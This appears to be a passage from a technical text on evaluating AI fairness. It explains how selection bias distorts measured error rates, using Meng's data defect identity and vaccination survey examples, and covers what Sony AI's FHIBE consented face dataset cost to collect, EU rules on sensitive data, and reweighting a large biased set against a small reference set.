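Take a population of *N* cases. Let *G* be 1 for each case that the model gets wrong and 0 for each case that it gets right, so that the average of *G* is the error rate. Let *R* be 1 for the *n* cases in the test set and 0 for all the others, and let *f* be *n*/*N*, the share of the population in the set. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the difference between the test set's average and the population's is

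$$\bar G_n-\bar G_N \;=\; \rho_{R,G}\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\times\;\sigma_G$$

- The correlation $\rho_{R,G}$ measures, across the whole population, how inclusion in the set goes together with error. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is negative if the set contains too few of the cases that the model gets wrong.
- The quantity factor depends only on the share of the population in the set. It is about 10 for a set that covers 1% of the population, 1 for a set that covers half, and 0 for a set that covers everyone.
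- The spread $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the values, which for an error rate *e* is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. If all cases had the same value, any sample would give the right average.

The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the cases got into the set. The test set's average of *G* is the population average of *RG* divided by the population average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation of *R* and *G* times their standard deviations. Since *R* is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and substituting this gives the three factors.

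In the earlier face-detection example, the program discarded 60 of every 1,000 photographs from group B, all of which the model would have misjudged. The correlation is −0.76, the quantity factor is 0.25 and the spread is 0.3. Their product is −5.7 points, the difference between the measured error rate of 4.3% and the true rate of 10%. Although the set contained 94% of group B's photographs, it understated the group's error rate by more than half.

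For yes-or-no values there is a simpler form. Let Δ be the inclusion rate of the cases that the model gets wrong minus the inclusion rate of those that it gets right. Substituting Meng's formula for the correlation between two yes-or-no variables gives

$$\text{bias} \;=\; e(1-e)\,\frac{\Delta}{f}$$

This form no longer includes the population size. The bias depends on how much more likely one kind of case is than the other to enter the set, relative to the overall inclusion rate.

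### How 2.3 million responses can be worth 400

Meng's main example is the US presidential election of 2016. He guessed that all the polls of the final weeks together had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. By comparing a large election survey with the actual results, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With support near 50%, this means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered the polls and 1.05% of everyone else did. The size of the error in Trump's share is then

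$$0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}}\times 0.5 \;\approx\; 2.5\text{ points}$$

A simple random sample of *n* people has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, which is also 2.5 points when *n* is 400. The 2.3 million responses are therefore about as accurate as 400 random ones, and their real margin of error is about 5 points. The usual formula would give less than 0.07 points.

The bias does not depend on the number of responses. A poll of 23,000 people with the same relative difference in response rates would also be off by 2.5 points. But the larger poll's confidence interval is one-tenth as wide, so its users would be more confident in the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

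A large enough share of the population can make up for some selection bias. Meng compares a survey sent to 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The quantity factor is 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the records, so the records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than 26 times the survey's. If the records covered half the population, the limit would be 13 times. Using a plausible correlation for the survey and the correlations he had found in election data, Meng would trust the 80% records over the survey, but he would not be confident about the 50% records. Coverage this high may be possible for a hospital's files on its own patients, but a collection of faces from the web covers only a tiny share of the people a face recognition system will be used on.

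### Three surveys of the same vaccination rate

Measuring a selection bias requires knowing the right answer, which is rare. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted how many adults had received a first vaccine dose, while several surveys asked people the same thing. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of them with the official count:

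| Survey | Responses | Source of respondents | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited from randomly drawn postal addresses | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | Random households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 per week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |

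The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the official vaccination rate in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were far from the official rate and too narrow to see on a graph. In April 2021, the Facebook survey had 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate of the national rate was no better than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official count also has errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison with the count 5% and 10% higher or lower.

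All three surveys weighted their responses to match the population's mix of ages and genders. The Census survey also weighted by education and race, and still overestimated the rate by more than ten points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, its error rose by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's error at that time was 11 points. Most of the difference between these two surveys therefore came from who answered, and weighting on recorded traits could not correct it.

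The Facebook survey's designers objected to judging it by a national average. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued that the survey was meant to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if the bias is stable. They calculated that ranking the US states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, one of the survey's worst weeks, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. For estimating a national average, the same responses could be worth a random sample of fewer than ten people.

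### Which biases cancel in a comparison

A disparity is also a comparison. If selection shifts the measured error rates by $b_A$ in group A and $b_B$ in group B, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (b_B-b_A)$$

If selection lowers both rates by 2 points, from 5% and 10% to 3% and 8%, the gap is still 5 points. The bias in the gap is the difference between the biases in the two rates.

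The same kind of selection in both groups does not usually produce equal biases, however, because the bias formula contains *e*(1 − *e*), which is nearly twice as large at an error rate of 10% as at 5%. The next table shows what a very large test set would measure under different patterns of selection:

| Cases that the model gets wrong are | Group A | Group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as others to be in the set | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
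| Half as likely, in both groups | 2.6% | 5.3% | 2.7 points |
| Twice as likely, in both groups | 9.5% | 18.2% | 8.7 points |
| Half as likely, in group B only | 5.0% | 5.3% | 0.3 points |
| Half as likely, in group A only | 2.6% | 10.0% | 7.4 points |

When selection works the same way in both groups, the gap in percentage points may shrink or grow, but group B's error rate stays at about twice group A's. Selection multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor in each group, so the odds ratio does not change. If the true error rates were equal, the measured rates would be too. An evaluator with good reason to think that selection worked the same way in both groups can therefore believe that a measured gap is real, and trust the ratio more than the difference.

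Selection that differs between groups can create a false gap, or hide a real one as the face-detection program did.

#### A test of cancellation

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, checked how much of the Facebook survey's bias cancelled when comparing women with men. Women's vaccination rate was about 7 percentage points higher than men's in the official data and about 5 points higher in the survey. The survey's typical error was 18 points for the overall rate and 3 points for the difference between women and men. It was about as accurate as a random sample of 7 people for the overall rate, and one of about 2,000 people for the difference.

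Most of the bias cancelled out, but the remainder made the measured gap more than a quarter smaller than the true one. Even 2,000 random responses are only about 1% as many as the survey collected.

Changes over time show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the survey estimated the vaccination rate in a given week about as accurately as a random sample of 15 people would, and the change from one week to the next about as accurately as a random sample of 10,000. But Bradley and colleagues point out that it greatly overestimated the increase over several months. A simple model from Reinhart and Tibshirani reconciles the two findings. In the model, half of the population is twice as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey, so the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. The bias hardly changes from one week to the next,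 but it grows from 3 to 12 percentage points as the true rate rises from 15% to 60%, even though nobody's willingness to respond changes.

In test sets, cancellation therefore works best when the groups' true error rates are close. It is least reliable for large disparities, which matter most, though these are also the hardest to hide completely.

### The break-even point

The usual measure of an estimate's total inaccuracy is its mean squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance. A very large biased set has almost no variance, so if its measured gap is off by *b*, its mean squared error is *b*². An unbiased set with *n* people per group has no bias, and with error rates of 5% and 10% its variance is

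$$\frac{0.05\times0.95+0.10\times0.90}{n}=\frac{0.1375}{n}$$

The two sets are equally accurate when these quantities are equal:

$$n=\frac{0.1375}{b^2}$$

If bias shifts the large set's gap by 2 points, *n* is 0.1375/0.02², or 344 people per group. With more people than that, the small set is more accurate on average than a biased set of any size. If the bias is only half a point, the small set needs more than 5,500 people per group.

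| Bias in the large set's gap | People per group for equal accuracy | Chance that this many people reveal the 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 55 | 17% |
| 3 points | 153 | 38% |
| 2 points | 344 | 71% |
| 1 point | 1,375 | Over 99% |
| 0.5 points | 5,500 | Over 99% |

Halving the large set's bias quadruples the number of people a small unbiased set needs to match it, so the small set is a good replacement only when the large one is badly biased. If the large set is also imbalanced, its own variance reduces the number needed. The million examples with a 1% minority have a standard error of 0.3 points, and if their bias is half a point, about 4,000 unbiased people per group would match them.

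#### Being more accurate is not the same as being reliable

At the break-even point, the small set's standard error equals the large set's bias. With 344 people per group, the standard error is 2 points, so a measured gap has to exceed 3.9 points to be statistically significant. A true gap of 5 points would be detected only about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires 432 people per group, as calculated earlier.

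The first row of the table is the extreme case. A bias of −5 points would hide the gap entirely in the large set. A small unbiased set with 55 people per group would be just as accurate, but it would miss the gap about five times in six, so neither set would be useful.

A large biased set can also answer a question that a more accurate small set cannot. Suppose an evaluator had firm evidence that the bias was no more than 2 points in either direction. If a very large set showed a gap of 4 points, the true gap would lie between 2 and 6 points. An unbiased set would need about 1,320 people per group, nearly four times the break-even number, to give a 95% interval that narrow.

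Without such evidence, the small set has the advantage that its confidence interval can be trusted. If the measured gap is biased by 2 points, a 95% interval contains the true gap about 83% of the time with 344 people per group, 48% of the time with 1,375, and 2% of the time with 5,500. Meng notes the irony that a small sample's wide interval gives some protection against the sample's own selection bias.

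Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed the same effect in tests of language models. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated each reply for satisfaction, to estimate the average rating in each of 63 categories. To imitate a biased collection, they made replies that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as other replies. With 5% of the replies labelled, the correlation between selection and rating was only about 0.03 in absolute value. Collecting more labels did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time.

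### When nobody knows the bias

The break-even calculation requires the size of the bias, which evaluators seldom know. Meng explains that a sample provides no direct information about its own data defect correlation, because *R* is 1 for every case in it. The vaccination surveys could be checked only because the government had counted vaccinations separately, but nobody keeps a similar count of a face recognition system's errors on everyone who might use it.

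An evaluator may still be able to put an upper limit on the effect of the bias. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, assume that a developer has one hospital's records and some facts about the national population. For instance, the developer might know the joint distribution of income and education, but only the average and variance of other traits, such as disability. Their method gives more weight to patients whose income and education are under-represented in the records. It then multiplies each patient's weight by the largest factor that the remaining causes of selection could account for. The result is an upper bound on the model's average error in the national population.

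The bound holds only if the hospital recorded every trait that affects selection and no kind of patient is missing altogether. To bound a gap between groups, an evaluator would need an upper bound for one group and a lower bound for the other, so the range of possible gaps could be wide.

#### Which population?

Scraped images raise a more basic difficulty. In *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, Meng (2022) states that the identity's only assumption about the sample is that its cases belong to the target population. A hospital's patients do belong to the national population of patients, but a press photograph of an actor does not belong to the population of images that a camera above an office door will take. No correlation between inclusion and error can describe this difference, because the camera's images had no chance of entering the collection and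 the press photograph is outside the target population.

The identity applies if the evaluator defines the population as all photographs of people on the web, but few users of the system would ask about that population. Even then, a photograph reaches the test set only if someone uploads it, a search engine returns it, a detector finds the face and annotators agree on a label. Small effects compound across these stages. If photographs that the model misjudges are 80% as likely as others to pass each of three stages, they are about half as likely to reach the test set.

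The identity also assumes the recorded values are right. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfectly random survey whose interviewer is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. Comparing the result with the true rate would suggest severe selection bias, although there is none. Wrong labels in a test set could mislead an evaluator in the same way, and a larger set would not correct them.

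#### Small sets can be biased too

Small sets can also have selection bias. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two also missed the official vaccination rate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60. Estimates from 29 surveys differed significantly from that rate, and the median error was 9.8 points.

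Even a random sample can be biased, because people can decline to take part. Yang and colleagues examined a random telephone survey in India that reached about 2,700 people a week and had a response rate of 55%. It overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 points on average, which made it about as accurate as nine random responses. It was still much more accurate than the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had 25,000 responses a week and was off by 37 points.

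Face recognition tests can lose participants in the same way. Suppose an evaluator draws names at random from group B, and 60% of the people the system recognises agree to take part, but only 50% of those it fails to recognise. The measured error rate would be 8.5% instead of the true 10%. If everyone in group A took part, the measured gap between the groups would be 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.

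A small set with a bias of its own needs more people to match the large one. If its gap is off by *a* and the large set's by *b*, the break-even point becomes

$$n=\frac{0.1375}{b^2-a^2}$$

If the large set has a bias of 2 points, an unbiased small set needs 344 people per group to match it. A small set with a bias of 1 point needs 458, and one with a bias of 1.5 points, as in the example of people declining to take part, needs 786. A small set with a bias of 2 points or more can't match the large set, however many people it includes.

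## What it costs to collect a balanced set

Avoiding selection bias and including enough people from each group both cost money, but few collectors publish how much. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE, Sony AI's image collection, with 27 other datasets of people and found cost information for only one, the Chicago Face Database. They published FHIBE's costs in detail, and these figures are the best available guide to what a diverse test set costs when all its subjects have agreed to take part.

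### From specification to release

Sony AI bought its images through data vendors, companies that recruit people online to supply or label data. According to Hutiri and Hoag, the team assessed ten vendors on price, schedule and the diversity of the people they could reach. It ran small trials with six and approved four after reviewing their security and privacy arrangements. Three vendors supplied the images.

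The quotas applied to the collection as a whole, and the vendors decided whom to recruit. Each person could submit up to ten pictures, including old ones, taken with a camera or phone released in 2011 or later. Pictures from the same week had to show different clothes, places and times of day. These rules produced more varied pictures than a studio would have, but made it harder to check who had sent them.

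Participants had to be adults and, because all the instructions were in English, pass a short English test. The team banned referral bonuses and told vendors not to help people sign up, so that nobody would feel rushed through the consent form. These precautions protect participants, but they also made an older person with little English and no experience of online work unlikely to take part. If models perform worse on such people's pictures, the set has some selection bias.

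Every subject signed a consent form that covered the public release of their face and biometric data. The recruitment message had to state the pay range and mention risks such as deepfakes. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated working time, and the median payment to subjects was 12 times that minimum.

The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and described the scene and what they were doing in it. Annotators added labels that had to be made consistently, such as the outlines of body parts. The project employed 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers. On random samples of 500 images, the vendors' outlines and landmarks agreed with those of Sony AI's own specialists more than 90% of the time. Labels for visible attributes such as hairstyle and body pose were less reliable, with vendors agreeing with each other about 70% of the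 time.

#### Where two-thirds of the images went

Sony AI kept 36% of the images it bought:

| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Bought from vendors | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or for not meeting the specification | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed because the sender might not be the person shown | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | About 1,800 |
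| Kept | 10,318 |

A few dozen of the last 1,800 images removed had minor faults or offensive content. Most of the rest probably came from groups that had too many images, which the team cut at random.

Some people had apparently sent in strangers' pictures to collect the payment. An automated web search led the team to remove 70 people, but it raised many false alarms and missed pictures on sites that require a login. Staff therefore also looked for inconsistencies, such as a landmark in the wrong country. After these checks, 2,017 people remained. The team searched by hand for pictures of 400 of them, chosen at random, and removed the 14 people (3.5%) it found online. At the same rate, a search for the other 1,617 would have found about 57 more. Some of those may be genuine participants, since people can submit pictures they have already posted.

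The team also had to remove bystanders, who had not consented. It used an image generator to paint over their whole bodies, because clothes or tattoos can identify someone whose face is hidden. The generator also painted over details such as number plates and bank cards, and staff then checked every image. The edits changed about 10% of the images, and models performed about as well on the edited images as on the originals in the four tasks the team compared.

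Anyone shown in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep the payment. Sony AI has committed to handling each request within 30 days, releasing a new version and telling registered users to delete the old one. Evaluators therefore need to record which version they used. Where possible, Sony AI replaces the withdrawn picture with a close match in pronouns, age group and ancestry. A group with only one or two people may have no suitable replacement, so it could shrink or disappear.

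### The accounts

The 28,703 images cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality assurance, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000. Discarded images cost as much as the others, so the price of a usable image is much higher:

| Unit | Image purchases only | With fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Image bought | $10.75 | $26 |
| Image kept | $30 | $74 |
| Person | $156 | $383 |
| Equivalent picture of a different person | $67 | $165 |

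The last row uses the earlier estimate that FHIBE's images are worth about 4,600 pictures of different people.

None of these figures includes salaries. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers worked on FHIBE, at least part-time, at various points over two to three years. If they spent an average of a fifth of their time on it for two and a half years, that would be 12.5 years of work. At $200,000 a year, that work would cost $2.5 million, over three times as much as everything else combined. These assumptions are only illustrative, but salaries were probably the largest expense.

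In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, says the team had not expected the dataset to be "that big of a deal". The vendors had never handled such a complicated request, and the team spent a lot of time building its own system to check their work. Xiang expects later projects to be much easier because they can copy the process. If so, the cost of a second set would be closer to the table's first column than to its second.

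GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 crowdsourced pictures of objects, cost $1.08 per image, excluding researchers' time. Sony AI paid about 28 times as much per image kept for FHIBE, excluding fixed costs. Pictures of objects require no biometric consent or demographic information, but FHIBE also has much more detailed annotations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from including people.

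The Chicago Face Database paid its participants $20 each, a figure that excludes studio and staff costs. The two Casual Conversations collections recorded 3,011 and 5,567 consenting people, but Xiang and colleagues found no published costs for either when they compared datasets. It is therefore hard to tell whether FHIBE was unusually expensive.

### Why the last groups cost most

When a collector advertises for participants, the common groups fill up first. After that, most of the people who respond belong to groups that are already full. Suppose that a share *q* of respondents belongs to the group the collector needs, and that checking each response costs *s*. The collector pays *w* for a picture, and a share *k* of the pictures pass the quality checks. The cost of a usable picture is then

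$$c = \frac{s/q + w}{k}$$

Suppose checking a response costs 90 cents. If group A makes up 90% of respondents, finding one member costs $0.90/0.9 = $1. If members accept $4 per picture and half of their pictures pass, each usable picture costs (1 + 4)/0.5 = $10. Group B makes up the other 10%, so finding one member costs $0.90/0.1 = $9. If members want $7 per picture and 40% of their pictures pass, each usable picture costs (9 + 7)/0.4 = $40. Most of the difference comes from the higher cost of finding people in group B.

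Collectors also have to raise pay as they run out of people willing to take part at the current rate. Suppose 100 people over 60 will take part for $20 each, but recruiting 200 requires offering $30. If everyone receives the same rate, the total rises from $2,000 to $6,000, so adding the second 100 people costs $40 per person.

FHIBE's vendors offered higher pay to groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged fraud. The images they excluded as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Older people and people with lighter skin were already scarce in the set. Higher pay can therefore both increase *w* and reduce *k*. A collector who raises the rate for a rare group should also budget for more checking.

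### Dividing a fixed budget

When groups differ in cost, the best division of the sample changes. As before, the variance of the measured gap is $\sigma_A^2/n_A + \sigma_B^2/n_B$, but the collector now has a fixed budget of $c_A n_A + c_B n_B$. One more dollar spent on group A buys $1/c_A$ cases and reduces the variance by about $\sigma_A^2/(c_A n_A^2)$. At the best division, a dollar does equally well in both groups:

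$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c_A n_A^2} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c_B n_B^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{\sigma_A/\sqrt{c_A}}{\sigma_B/\sqrt{c_B}}$$

Each group's size should be proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its cost per case. If cases cost $10 in group A and $40 in group B and the standard deviations are equal, the set should have twice as many cases from group A as from group B, although the collector would still spend twice as much on group B.

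With error rates of 5% and 10%, group B's larger standard deviation pulls the ratio back to about 1.45. The table compares four ways of reaching an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

| Design | Group A | Group B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 560 | 385 | $21,000 |
| Equal groups | 432 | 432 | $21,600 |
| Fewest people | 355 | 488 | $23,100 |
| 90% group A, 10% group B | 2,690 | 299 | $38,900 |

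Even though group B costs four times as much per person, equal groups are only 3% more expensive than the best design, and they also give a reasonably precise error rate for each group. The formula matters more when the costs differ greatly, for instance when the collector already has good pictures of group A and only has to label them. With equal standard deviations and costs of $1 and $100 per person, the best design has ten times as many people from group A as from group B and costs 40% less than equal groups.

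#### How many pictures to buy from each person

Recruiting a person usually costs more than buying another picture from someone who has already signed up. Suppose recruitment and consent cost $c_p$ per person and each picture costs $c_i$. With *m* pictures per person and an intraclass correlation of *r*, the cost of information equivalent to one picture of a different person is

$$\frac{(c_p + m\,c_i)\,[1+(m-1)r]}{m}$$

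This is lowest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_i}\times\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If recruitment costs $30, a picture costs $10 and *r* is 0.3, the best number of pictures per person is 2.6. The cost is $32 with three pictures per person, compared with $40 with one and $37.50 with six. By this formula, FHIBE's average of about six per main subject would be cheapest only if recruiting someone cost about 15 times as much as a picture. But FHIBE also has to test face verification, which requires at least two pictures of each person.

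### Costs other than money

People in small groups are easier to identify, so recruiting them for a test set puts their privacy at greater risk than other people's. Sony AI removed names and exact locations from FHIBE. It also withheld each person's height, weight, disability, pregnancy status and country of residence, and published only totals for these. Users of the public set therefore can't test whether a model works less well for disabled people, although Sony AI collected the information. FHIBE does include each person's pronouns, and Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that publishing them could expose people to discrimination in some countries.

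Seeking out people from rare groups can cause harm. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to reduce racial bias in which collectors approached homeless people of colour, who may have needed the money too much to refuse. They also discuss a study that obtained consent from its participants but trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart, which could help the Chinese authorities monitor Uyghurs. They still consider sensitive data crucial for measuring bias, since models may misjudge even people who stay out of datasets.

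A collector can avoid asking personal questions by having annotators guess, but a wrong guess about someone's gender or race can hurt the person. Privacy laws may also require the collector to disclose these guesses to anyone who asks what data it holds about them.

For legal reasons, Sony AI did not recruit people for FHIBE in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. More than a quarter of the US population lives in those four states. Andrews and colleagues single out the same states as places where face-scanning software raises legal problems. An Illinois law, for example, requires consent for biometric data even when a picture is already public. The team also left out children because of privacy and rights concerns, so FHIBE provides no evidence about how models perform on them.

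Asking for consent also changes the pictures. People who submit photographs of themselves tend to be close to the camera and in the centre of the frame. FHIBE scored 70 on the Vendi score, a measure of visual variety. Two sets of web pictures, FACET and MIAP, scored 94 and 151, while the two Casual Conversations collections scored 29 and 42. On many tasks, models performed better on FHIBE than on web pictures, probably in part because its pictures are easier. An error rate measured on FHIBE may therefore be lower than the same model's error rate on pictures from a street camera.

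Collecting images without consent is cheaper at first, but the set may later be withdrawn. Anyone could view the portraits in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, but the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer provides them. Its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that this is because European data protection law now covers many of the faces. The organisation instead offers the original outputs of the commercial classifiers, so researchers can reanalyse the 2018 results but can't get the set from its makers to test a newer model on the same faces. Creators have withdrawn seven of the 27 datasets in Xiang and colleagues' comparison.

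### Sensitive data under EU law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not process data about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but people must give it freely. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) notes the argument that free consent may be impossible in hiring, because applicants depend on the employer who is asking for it.

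The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to process sensitive data in order to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the conditions include the following:

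- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and strictly limits who can see them.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

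These conditions suit a company that tests its own system privately. They appear to rule out a public test set because no one else is allowed to access the data, so a project like FHIBE would still need consent. The deletion rule may also make it hard to keep a private reference set for testing later models.

Organisations can already use this permission, but the AI Act's requirement to examine high-risk systems for bias applies only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The new article does not require organisations to check other systems for bias.

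The rules could still change. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping this kind of processing "strictly necessary" and clearly limited. The final text keeps the phrase "strictly necessary". A separate proposal would amend data protection law more broadly. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026, which included making it easier to use personal data to train AI, but the proposal was not yet law.

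#### Measuring a gap without seeing the group labels

A company may be able to measure a gap between groups without learning which group each person belongs to. He and colleagues describe a method called multi-party computation. A trusted third party takes the number *x* that stands for a person's group and a random number *r*. It keeps *x* − *r* and gives the company *x* + *r*. If *x* is 1 and *r* is 37, the company sees 38 and the third party stores −36. Neither number reveals the group on its own, but their average is *x*. Cryptographic software can use both numbers to calculate each group's hiring rate without revealing anyone's group to the company.

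Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to the group results. He and colleagues cite tests in which 1,000 people were enough for reliable results at one level of protection, but more than 5,000 were needed at a level ten times as strict. The method therefore suits large collections better than small reference sets.

Both methods still depend on people's willingness to share their data. In a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe by He and colleagues, participants ranked the type of information and the privacy protection as most important when asked directly, but the fairness goal and the payment mattered more when they chose between realistic scenarios. They also trusted research centres more than companies. If willingness to share differs between successful and unsuccessful applicants, and that difference is larger in one group than in another, the measured gap between the groups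 will be biased even if the calculation is perfectly private.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A company with a large collection of existing pictures might reasonably object to paying FHIBE's prices. By the break-even calculation, if selection bias shifts the measured gap in the existing pictures by 2 points, an unbiased set needs 344 people per group to match them. At $67 for each picture of a different person, that costs about $46,000 for two groups. If the bias is only half a point, the unbiased set needs 5,500 people per group and costs about $740,000. For that money, the company could label many of its existing pictures or collect training data from the group on which its model performs worst.

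But the company can't tell from its existing pictures whether the bias is 2 points or half a point, and without trusted test data it can't tell whether the new training data helped. It can use a modest reference set to measure both well enough for many decisions, and combining that set with unlabelled data can reduce the cost further. The set in the $21,000 example above would detect a gap of 5 points, which is precise enough for many companies to decide whether to fix a model.

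Organisations can also share the cost. FHIBE is free to use and can test models on eight vision tasks and on answering questions about pictures. If 50 organisations used it, the purchases and fixed costs would come to about $15,000 per organisation. Andrews and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations form consortia to pay for collection and the systems that manage consent. They also suggest that conferences accept dataset proposals before collection begins, so researchers don't spend years on a set that nobody will publish.

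A shared set is a poor substitute when the intended use is unusual or sensitive. FHIBE's terms prohibit using it to evaluate systems for law enforcement, emotion recognition, or certain high-risk applications in education, work and immigration. Errors in those systems can do some of the most serious harm, but their developers have to pay for their own collection or find another source.

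## Combining a small labelled set with larger existing data

A company that can afford a reference set of only a few hundred people often has far more data of other kinds. It may own a large labelled collection with heavy selection bias, or thousands of unlabelled pictures from its own cameras. The evaluator can weight the biased collection to resemble the reference set, but has to estimate the missing labels for the unlabelled pictures.

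### Weighting the large set to resemble the small one

If night-time pictures are four times as common in the reference set as in the large set, counting each one in the large set four times restores the right proportion. A full list of the differences between two sets is rarely available, but a classifier can estimate these weights without one. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) adapted an older technique for comparing two distributions and introduced this use of a small reference set to train image generators, which produce new pictures similar to those they were trained on.

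They trained a classifier to guess which of the two sets an image came from. If *c*(*x*) is the probability that image *x* came from the reference set, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{large}}}{n_{\text{reference}}}\times\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

The first factor compensates for the difference in size between the sets. The second factor is the odds, which are high for images that look typical of the reference set.

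In one experiment with face images, women made up 90% of the large set and half of the small reference set. A generator trained on both sets without weights produced too many women. Weighting the training images reduced the gap between the generator's gender mix and the reference set's by 49.3% on average. The reduction was 23.9% when women made up 80% of the large set, and 32.5% when the two sets differed in both gender and hair colour. The classifier that supplied the weights used no gender labels.

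#### What changes when the aim is evaluation

An evaluator applies the same weights to the model's errors. If $G_i$ is 1 when the model gets case *i* of the large set wrong and 0 when it gets it right, the weighted error rate is

$$\hat e_w = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,G_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The large set must therefore have trustworthy answers, while the reference set needs none for this step. Mistakes in the weights are also harder to notice than an imbalance in a generator's pictures, which anyone can find by counting the men and women. An error rate calculated with bad weights can look perfectly normal.

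Suppose a face recognition model errs on 2% of group B's daytime pictures and 30% of its night pictures. Night pictures make up 20% of a reference set of 400 pictures of group B, and 5% of a large set of 100,000. The true error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, but the unweighted large set gives 3.4%. The odds that a night picture comes from the reference set rather than the large one are 80/5,000. Multiplying these odds by 250, the ratio of the set sizes, gives each night picture a weight of 4. The weight of a daytime picture is 250 × 320/95,000, or about 0.84. With these weights, the large set also gives 7.6%.

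The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the reference set alone. The reference set would need about 2,100 pictures to be that precise on its own. Enlarging the biased set further would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the share of night pictures, which the evaluator still has to estimate from 400 people.

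#### When the large set lacks a kind of case

Weights cannot make up for cases that are missing from the large set. If the large set had no night pictures, its weighted error rate would be 2%, however many pictures it contained. An average weight of 0.8 instead of 1 would be a warning sign, caused by the large set having no pictures to represent the fifth of the reference set taken at night. The evaluator could use the large set for daytime and the 80 reference pictures for night, but the standard error would then be 1.2 points, hardly better than with the reference set alone.

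Choi and colleagues assume that both sets cover the same kinds of case, and they leave partial overlap to future research. The estimate also becomes unreliable when a kind of case has very few examples. If only 100 of the 100,000 pictures were taken at night, each would have a weight of 200, and one more error among them would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points.

Weighting also requires that pictures with the same weight be equally difficult in both sets. A classifier can learn that a web collection has too few night pictures, but those pictures may come from professional photographers and the reference set's from a cheap door camera. In Meng's identity, weights remove only the part of the correlation between inclusion and error that comes from differences the classifier can detect. The vaccination surveys still had this problem after weighting.

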